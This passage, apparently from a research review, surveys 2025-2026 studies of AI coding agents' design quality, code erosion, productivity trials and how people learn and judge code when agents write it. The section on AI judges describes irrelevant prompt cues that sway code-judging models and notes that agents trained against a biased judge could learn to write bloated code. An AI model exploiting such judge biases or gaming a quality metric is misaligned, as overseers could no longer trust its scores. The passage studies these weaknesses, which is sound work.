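The most direct comparison of human and AI designs comes from a postgraduate course on maintainable software at the University of Auckland. In *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026) used the course's first assignment, programming the board game Kalah in Java. Each player has one store and six houses, which start with four seeds each. The players take turns moving seeds around the board, trying to collect the most. A student's program must pass 19 tests, each a full game, and should also be easy to maintain.

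The researchers kept the projects that passed every test: 93 from 2021, before AI coding tools were widely available, and 57 from 2024. They don't know how many of the 2024 students used AI. To check whether AI could have done the whole assignment, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models typical of that period, attempt it 90 times each. Neither passed once, so the students must have done a good part of the work.

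In March 2026, the researchers gave the same assignment to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using three versions of the prompt. The first asked only for standard Java style, and the second also asked for a clear object-oriented design. The third and most detailed told the model to build its classes around the concepts in the game's rules, give each class a single responsibility and keep functions short. Each model attempted the assignment 90 times with each prompt and had up to five chances to repair a program that failed. Of the 810 programs, 795 eventually passed.

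With the most detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fewer code smells per thousand lines than either group of students, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more. The AI projects were generally smaller and had less total coupling, but their largest class held a bigger share of the code, between 41% and 52%, compared with 31% in a typical 2021 project and 40% in a typical 2024 project.

The clearest difference was in which concepts had their own class. The researchers looked for six concepts, including the pit, the general word for a house or a store.

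| Projects | Typical number of concepts | Board | Game | Player | Pit | House | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 5 | 82% | 68% | 86% | 63% | 78% | 70% |
| Students, 2024 | 4 | 81% | 63% | 98% | 32% | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 100% | 33% | 98% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

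Guidance in the prompt helped, but only partly. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically wrote the whole game as a single class of 108 lines. With the most detailed prompt, it typically wrote four classes, and its code smells fell from 425 to 207 per thousand lines. For GPT-5.4, the brief request for a clear design cut smells from 71 to 20 per thousand lines, and the detailed version cut them only slightly further, to 16. Even when told to build its classes around the game's concepts, GPT-5.4 never created one for a house or a store.

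Zhang and colleagues see this as oversimplification and recommend that people keep control of how to divide a program into classes. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A program can play Kalah with a list of 14 numbers, one for each pit. A House class would probably make it easier to add a variant in which some houses follow special rules, but if the rules never change, the list may be the better design. Nobody extended any of these programs, so the study can't show which were easier to change. The results do show that the models tended strongly toward certain designs, and that a general instruction only partly changed this.

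The 2024 students' projects were closer to the AI projects on many measures, but they had more code smells than the 2021 projects. One possible reason is that students took AI-written code that didn't quite work and patched it by hand. But these were different students in a different year, so AI may not be the cause.

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports the opposite result on smells. Java code from four models had significantly more smells than human code, and quality fell as the tasks got harder. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of counting smells. Prompt wording could also reverse such a comparison, since GPT-5.4's code had more than four times as many smells without design guidance as with the most detailed guidance.

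### Extending earlier code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents plan for change by making them extend their own programs, which a board game written in one go can't test. It has 36 projects with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent sees only the new requirements and its existing code. In one project, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for pieces of text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone soon has to undo that decision.

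The researchers measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass of

*C* × √*L*,

where *L* is its number of lines and *C* is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions where *C* is above 10.

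Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 63%. If the agent splits the large function into two with a complexity of 10 each, erosion drops to zero, even if the program is no easier to understand. The measure is useful for comparing agents that aren't optimizing for it, but it would be a poor training target.

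Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' projects, and verbosity increased in 75.5%. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The table compares code from several models with 473 public Python projects written mostly by people.

| Source of code | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
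| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid bloated code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Public Python projects | Not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The low pass rates partly reflect strict marking. A stage counts as passed only if the program also passes every test from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make all the later stages fail. When the researchers ignored the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages.

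The table also bears on the claim that more capable models write worse code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarises a study by Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, which found that more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly coupled code, and that detailed prompts didn't prevent this. In SlopCodeBench, Claude's code became slightly more eroded from one version to the next, while OpenAI's became much cleaner as its models passed more stages. So it doesn't seem inevitable that more capable models write more bloated code. Bloat may depend on what each company rewards in training, though two families of models aren't enough to establish that.

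A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid brought GPT 5.5's erosion below the average for the public projects and its verbosity close to theirs. With this prompt, the model passed 11 fewer of the 196 stages. In most cases, quality started higher but still declined from stage to stage.

These results are good evidence that agents left alone let their code get messier, but weaker evidence that the mess caused later failures, because the later stages may have been harder. The standard prompt included an instruction to solve the current problem but none to tidy the code. A developer with taste would notice when the code needed tidying, but a client without taste could also schedule tidying every few weeks. Newer Claude and GPT models have replaced all the models in the table.

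### Following a project's design rules

In real projects, the team that owns the code makes many of the design decisions. It may require a particular database, or forbid the code that renders web pages from accessing the data directly. An agent may know these rules and still struggle to follow them.

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, asked agents to build the same web service in eight frameworks (ready-made foundations for websites), then added requirements about its structure. The share of individual checks that the more capable agents passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points once all the requirements applied. (Ghimire and Damian give the figure as 27.) The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2 and others from around the start of 2026, all now out of date.

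Most of this loss came from ordinary coding mistakes rather than poor design. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by about 19 points and requiring a simpler database lowered them by 14, while requiring separate layers for business rules and technical details lowered them by 9. The researchers gave no credit to programs that broke a structural rule, but the average loss would still have been 28 points if they had ignored rule-breaking. The agents mostly built the required structure but made mistakes inside it, such as faulty database queries. Better coding skill could fix those mistakes without any improvement in taste.

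Rules that nobody has written down are harder for agents to follow. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected design constraints from past code reviews in public projects. They matched 1,787 of them to 495 reported problems and had agents write fixes. On the easier of the two sets of problems, agents passed the tests 70% to 76% of the time. Across both sets, they satisfied the design constraints only 33% to 50% of the time.

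Whether a fix passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the design, with an association never above 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Switching to a better model raised the share of passing fixes much more than it raised design satisfaction. Giving the agent the relevant constraints lowered the violation rate by at most about 6 percentage points, leaving it above 30%.

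One of the problems comes from Django, a popular framework for websites, where a search could return duplicate results. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro removed the duplicates with a simple command and passed every test. Django's developers had once accepted the same solution, then withdrawn it because it failed with PostgreSQL. They settled on a better one almost ten years later. Yu and colleagues rightly use the case to show what tests miss. But experienced developers had made the same mistake, and a test that used PostgreSQL would probably have caught it, so the agent lacked knowledge of the project's history more than it lacked taste.

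In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers, the people who decide whether to accept changes to a project, would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests. The study covered three public projects, and the estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, which human contributors routinely do. The result is therefore better evidence of how much to trust a test score than of the limits of AI.

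Ghimire and Damian report that Cervantes, Kazman and Cai found that a model's code matched the intended design more closely when they gave the model an architecture document. Other controlled experiments with instruction files found little or no improvement in how many tasks agents completed. Both results can be right, because a document can make code fit the intended design without making it more likely to work.

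Instructions for agents also have to be accurate. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules that developers had written for agents about which parts of a program may use which others. The existing code already broke 33 of the rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An agent in such a project has instructions that describe a different design from the one in the code. It can point out the conflict, but the team has to decide which design to follow.

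### Expert designs for faster code

Some designs are easier to judge because a computer can measure the result. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on GPU kernels, small programs that run AI models' heavy calculations on graphics chips. Each agent attempted 26 tasks twice, once alone and once with an expert's explanation of a good design. The explanation contained no finished code.

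In one task, a program has to update a large rectangular table of numbers five times. The obvious method rewrites the whole table at each step. The expert design uses smaller square tables to combine several updates, and changes the large table only when necessary. It gives nearly the same answer with less computation.

With the expert's explanation, the average speed-up for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 1.69 to 2.49, so their programs ran about 47% faster than the ones they designed alone. Each model had up to 350 turns to find a good design unaided. Human design knowledge therefore still helped recent models a lot in this field in autumn 2026. But the explanations came from some of the best specialist code in the world, so the unaided models may well have matched or beaten an ordinary developer. Models can also learn an expert design once it is public.

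### Taste in choosing experiments

The best evidence that AI can have something like taste comes from work on research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines this as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests the last two with eight tasks from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

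The study separates taste from coding skill by dividing the work between two roles. The researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports the results, without knowing whether the researcher is human. The researcher uses the report to choose the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

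The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the topic beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task. The models had to beat the best attempt out of about three, and the expert who produced it varied between tasks.

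The main measure is how much computing time the researcher needs to reach a given result. If an expert takes 40 hours and a model reaches the same result in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it typically needed about 17 hours to reach what an expert reached in 40. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a person's.

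On this measure, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models have thus improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at surpassing it.

The models also had weaknesses. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature, but they found none in the human submissions either.

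### From research taste to software design

Some software work closely resembles these tasks. When a website is slow, a developer has several possible causes to investigate, a clear measure of success, and experiments that produce results within minutes. The TasteVal results give good reason to expect agents to become excellent at this, if they aren't already.

Deciding whether to copy the booking module is different, because no score appears when the agent finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this difference by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, the result suggests that a clear measure of success accounts for a good part of the models' advantage.

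TasteVal also gives every researcher the problem to work on, but software developers often have to decide which problem is worth solving. Evidence on whether AI can make that kind of judgement is mixed. *rTaste* (2026) cites one study in which AI only partly reproduced experts' preferences among research ideas, and another in which it did little better than chance. It also cites research in which models could predict which of two published ideas would perform better. A model that disagrees with experts isn't always wrong, because the experts may misjudge which ideas will work.

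TasteVal makes it harder to argue that machines can't choose well when information is missing, although it tests choosing experiments, which differs from choosing between two working designs. None of these researchers directly compared people and models on software designs, which would best answer Su's objection about how people define taste.

### Training on people's preferences

A company that wanted its agents to have better design taste could start by collecting pairs of working designs and asking experienced developers which they prefer. It could then train a *reward model*, a model that gives each design a score, to agree with those choices. A common formula for the chance that people prefer design A to design B is

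1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)),

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the developers' choices as well as possible. The coding agent then practises on new tasks, with these scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Old code reviews already contain much of the raw material for these experiments. Yu and colleagues built a tool that extracts design suggestions from reviewers' comments and checks whether the project adopted them. It produced 10,885 design constraints, each describing a problem, one or more solutions, and when each solution applies. Developers create similar records every day when they accept or reject an agent's work.

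This method trains the agent to copy the reviewers' preferences, good and bad. If they follow a fashion that makes code harder to change, the agent will learn to follow it too. The agent also learns what reviewers thought when they read the code, which may differ from what they would think after working with it for a year.

### Biases of AI judges

Asking people to compare millions of designs would be slow and expensive, so companies have a strong reason to use AI judges. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how reliable such judges are. They asked models to choose between two pieces of code, one known to be better. They then added irrelevant cues to the prompt, such as a hint that an authority favoured one piece or that one had been refined.

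The judges' accuracy rose when the cue favoured the right answer and fell substantially when it favoured the wrong one, even though the code was the same. Distracting text alone reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77% to 63%. Some of the other judges were small open models, so the strongest current models may be harder to mislead.

Irrelevant cues probably influence AI judges partly because they often accompany good answers in the training data. Longer answers may contain more useful detail on average, and experts' recommendations are usually better than random ones. A model that learns to rely on these cues will judge well most of the time, but go wrong when the longer or expert-recommended answer is worse. Judges can also favour their own answers or answers shown in a particular position.

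Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which redundant code could sway an AI judge even though it didn't change how the program worked. This bias is especially troublesome for design, because agents trained to score well with a judge that favored extra code would learn to write bloated programs. That may be one source of the bloat in SlopCodeBench, but nobody outside the companies that train the agents knows enough about the training to say.

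Researchers can easily remove most of the effect of position by showing the judge each pair of programs in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree. This does not reduce a preference for length, because changing the order does not change which program is longer. When one program works and the other is broken, researchers can catch the judge's errors by running both, but they have no equivalent test for comparing two working designs, so a biased judge can go unnoticed for much longer. The same doubt applies to the violation rates that Yu and colleagues report, because they used a language model to check each fix against the design constraints.

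### Learning from later changes

A company could reward designs that turn out to be easy to extend, instead of relying on opinions. One agent would write a program, and another would then add several features the first hadn't known about. The first agent would earn a higher reward if the additions worked and took little effort. SlopCodeBench already has most of what this needs. At GPT 5.5's average cost of $1.51 per stage, a thousand projects with five stages each would cost about $7,600, which is very little for a large AI company.

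The method can misjudge the original design. A later feature might fail because the second agent made a mistake, so the company would need to repeat each extension several times. A program that agents find easy to extend may also be hard for people to read. That matters quite a lot if someone has to find out why a refund went wrong, though less if people stop reading code.

Design quality itself could also matter less as changes become easier to make. If an agent can update both copies of the booking module in a minute, the duplication adds little work, provided the agent doesn't miss one. The cleaner design is then better mainly because it has no second copy to overlook.

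The biggest difficulty is deciding which later features to use in training. If every practice project grew in all directions, agents would learn to prepare for changes that most clients never want, and would write dozens of classes for a simple board game. Records from thousands of real projects would give better estimates of which changes are likely. An agent could learn from them that clinics that add online cancellation usually want rescheduling next, but not that a particular clinic is about to merge with a nearby practice.

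## Experiments on people: who gains from AI, and who learns to judge

Somebody has to tell an agent about plans such as the clinic's merger, and then judge whether the result is any good. Researchers have tested whether this requires a programmer, and whether people who leave the coding to AI learn enough to judge its work. These experiments take a long time, so nearly all used models that newer ones have since replaced.

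Skill can affect both how fast a developer works with AI and how much the AI helps, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose an experienced developer adds online cancellation in an hour by hand and in 50 minutes with an agent, while a beginner needs eight hours by hand and two with the agent. The experienced developer is still faster, but the beginner gains far more from the AI. Experts can therefore gain little from AI even though their expertise still matters.

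### METR's trial of experienced developers

In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers who had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, wrote a simple web server about 56% faster than those who didn't. The task may have favored Copilot, because models have probably seen many such servers in training and the programmers didn't have to fit their code into a large existing project.

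*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of AI on real work. The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

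| Source | Effect of AI on the time a job takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI probably did slow these developers down, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The developers were generally fairly good at estimating how long each job would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

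Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. This fits Naur's view of programming, since the developers already had the theory of the program in their heads and the AI had only the text. But the trial included no beginners, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

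### Why METR couldn't repeat the measurement

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger.

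The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

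A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten jobs of equal length. AI saves no time on five of them and 80% on the other five, so the average saving is 40%. If the developer holds back three of the jobs where AI saves time, the average saving on the remaining seven is 23%.

The same thing had happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the second trial, estimates savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the context, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high estimates.

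Surveys avoid the problem of job selection but depend on people's impressions, which were wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the measure. One likely reason is that people use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains.

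So the slowdown is good evidence about the tools of early 2025 and about how badly people can misjudge their own speed, but very weak evidence about agents like the ones that rewrote Bun.

### Programming, writing and knowing the subject

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, studied which skills help people direct an agent when they can't see the code. They recruited 100 students in Zürich who had taken an introductory computing course. The students took tests of computing knowledge and general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert. They also tried sample applications, such as a meal planner, and prompted an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to copy or extend them.

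| Skill | Correlation with success | After allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing knowledge | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | Not applicable |
| Clear writing | 0.29 | 0.19, which could be chance |

Computing knowledge and writing skill together accounted for about 21% of the variation in success, and computing knowledge contributed roughly twice as much as writing skill. The researchers hid the code, so computing knowledge can't have helped students by letting them read it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computing courses may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them useful vocabulary. Better essay writers wrote clearer prompts, and students with clearer prompts tended to get better results. More frequent users of language models did slightly worse, so frequent use alone doesn't seem to teach people to direct an agent well.

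Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, seem to have found the opposite. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Both ran on GPT-4.1. With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming built more accurate pages, but with the agent, novices did as well as experts.

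The most likely explanation is that these students had a written list of requirements, and they copied about 79% of their prompts to the agent from it. In Zürich, the students had only a working example and had to describe its behaviour themselves. Programming knowledge therefore seems to matter much less once somebody has written the specification. That supports the view that stating intent precisely is a large part of the remaining skill, at least with models from 2025. Agents like SWE-Clar's, which learned most of what they needed by asking questions, might narrow the gap between the two kinds of user, but nobody in these experiments had one.

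There is less evidence on people who can't program at all. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a laboratory study in which non-programmers prompted less successfully than even novice programmers. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people described data transformations to a model or another person. Those with programming experience had a modest advantage, but giving plenty of examples helped more. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) points out that most researchers study either professionals or students, and seldom compare them directly with non-developers.

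None of these experiments measured domain expertise. The Zürich researchers deliberately chose tasks that anyone could understand, which removed the practice manager's main advantage over a programmer. The closest evidence is *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares, 2026), a case study of a firm that programs industrial robots. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots for success with the agent, and results improved as the engineers learned to use it. But they were all robot engineers, so the study can't show how someone who knew nothing about robots would have done.

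A beginner's success can also depend on someone else checking the work. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and Malik, 2026) found that less experienced users of coding agents on GitHub submitted more code and left more of the verification to reviewers.

### What people learn while AI writes the code

Reviewers can check code partly because they have written a lot of it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether people still learn when AI can write the code. Fifty-two developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant running GPT-4o that could produce the complete answer. Afterwards everyone took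 a quiz without AI.

Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The difference in completion time, about 23 minutes against 25, could easily be due to chance. Quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how Trio fails.

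Results also varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
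| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven who asked AI only about concepts scored about as well as the developers without AI, and were no slower. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so perhaps those seven were more curious and would have learned more whatever they did.

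In most later experiments, people learned less when AI wrote the code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) compared 55 first-year students who had either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming tasks and the web search group 69%, but the ChatGPT group remembered less about the tasks, scoring 41% against 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the difference came from what they took in at the start.

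In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who had used the agent understood their own code much less well than those who had used the chatbot. When all the students then had to add features without the agent, the agent's users did about as well as the others, apparently because starting from better code made up for understanding it less.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted errors in short programs and asked 35 students, academics and developers to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with an AI chatbot, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. So people do learn something from working with AI. Using the chatbot also saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they needed only half a minute longer to search for the errors.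 For programs this small, that looks worthwhile if somebody catches the errors they missed. In a large system, understanding the code could take much longer.

Not every study finds a loss. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person study that found no major difference in comprehension, and Bergh and Vassar cite an early study in which AI improved beginners' coding without significantly affecting what they remembered a week later. But small studies can easily miss a real difference.

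Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that people who hand coding over to AI learn less about the code in the short run. They are much weaker evidence about judgement. The researchers tested recall, comprehension and the ability to find errors, but they didn't ask participants which of two working designs was better or follow them for a year. People may also no longer need some of the knowledge they lose. One of Balepur's students asked what the point of learning all this was when AI could build it.

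### Osmani's argument about taste

Osmani (2026) argues in *Earning taste and judgment* that people will need taste to decide whether what the AI built is any good. Osmani, a software engineer, attributes almost all of his taste to thousands of repetitions of routine work, such as fixing bugs and writing standard code. Employers needed that work done, and taste was a by-product. Agents now do the work, so Osmani thinks junior developers will have to acquire taste on purpose.

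He gives an example from Scott Hanselman of Microsoft. Two parts of a program sometimes finish in the wrong order, so someone adds a short pause, and the fault disappears in testing. A senior developer recognises that the pause only hides the fault, but a junior who skips the review releases the change, and the site later crashes.

Osmani's evidence is mainly his own career, and people can be wrong about how they learned something. Shen and Tamkin's results support his point about learning from errors, but they don't show that a developer needs thousands of repetitions. Writing the same kind of form for the fiftieth time probably taught very little.

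He advises developers to read far more code than they generate, keep a log of agents' mistakes, build a few things by hand, and study one system until it fails. He also recommends writing a rubric for good code and applying it to fifty AI-written changes. The rubric exercise is probably useful practice, but it fits badly with his claim that lasting value lies in work nobody else can grade, because a developer who writes down exactly what makes a design good has made it easier for a company to train an agent on the same standard.

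### Learning without the routine work

One way people might learn taste without doing the routine work is by reviewing what agents produce. Among Balepur's agent users, those who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the file-by-file reviewers also knew more beforehand, and they still understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. Reviewing teaches little if people don't notice what is wrong. Osmani cites a study by Shaw and Nave in which participants accepted incorrect AI answers nearly 80% of the time. A junior developer who reviews a change and then reads an experienced reviewer's comments on it would at least find out what they missed.

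There is stronger evidence for questioning the agent, from the developers who asked about concepts or for explanations. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, found that those who got unstuck on their own terms had first built the knowledge they were missing. An agent can help with that at any hour, but the learner has to want the explanation even when the finished code is already there.

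People could also learn by building far more projects. In Oertel's experiment, programming with AI took 59% as long as programming by hand. At that rate, someone can finish about 1.7 projects in the time one used to take, and will learn more overall if they learn more than 59% as much from each. With an agent ten times as fast as a person, they would need to learn only a little over a tenth as much from each. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI, though the survey didn't test those skills.

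This seems the most promising way to develop taste in particular, because it shortens the wait for feedback. A developer who copied the clinic's booking module used to find out six months later that it was a mistake, and only if they still worked there. Now a learner can have an agent build both versions, ask for online rescheduling, and see the same afternoon which version is harder to change. A junior could make more design decisions in a month this way than in several years of routine work. None of these experiments has tested this approach, and the learner would still need someone who knows which changes real clients ask for.

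### When nobody pays for the learning

A skill can stay valuable while the usual way of learning it disappears. Suppose a junior developer costs a firm $80,000 a year and writes routine code worth $70,000. The firm is in effect paying $10,000 a year to train a future senior. If an agent can write the same code for $5,000, the junior's code is worth no more than that to the firm, and the training costs at least $75,000 a year.

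A senior developer's judgement is worth as much as before, and perhaps more if fewer people acquire it. But a firm that pays to train a junior developer can lose them to a competitor, so each firm would rather hire developers whom others have trained. Employers could therefore cut junior hiring, as some already have, even if they all expect to need experienced developers in ten years.

A shortage of senior developers would raise their pay, which would give more people a reason to pay for their own training but also give AI companies more reason to automate senior developers' work. The automation may well arrive first, because training a senior developer takes years and TasteVal's results suggest that models are improving much faster than that.

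Employers also need a way to tell who has learned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that a programmer who uses AI to practise better and one who uses it instead of practising can produce the same work. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. The records are consistent with the idea that supervised contests without AI admit the first kind of programmer and exclude the second. A portfolio of finished software doesn't show which kind of programmer made it, so a firm that hires for judgement might do better to show candidates two working designs and ask which they would reject, and why.

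## How people and agents divide the work in practice

At work, people decide what to ask an agent for, how much to leave to it and whether to read the result, whereas in experiments researchers choose the tasks and often the tools. Records of real use cover far more people than any experiment, but people who rely heavily on agents differ from those who don't, which makes it harder to tell what the agents caused.

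### 400,000 sessions with Claude Code

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how people and agents divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and Claude responds to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Just over half of the sessions were mainly for writing, fixing or testing code. In the others, people used Claude to run software, plan changes, understand existing systems, analyse data or write documents.

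Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript, list the meaningful decisions and classify each as planning or execution. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions settle which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

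That fits Paxton's view that agents will take over execution before judgement. It provides little evidence about taste, because choosing whether to copy or extend the clinic's booking module could count either as choosing an approach or as choosing which files to change.

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depends on how precisely the user directs Claude, what they ask it to check, and which of them corrects the other. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it gets one wrong.

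A session is a verified success if the model judges that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
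| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

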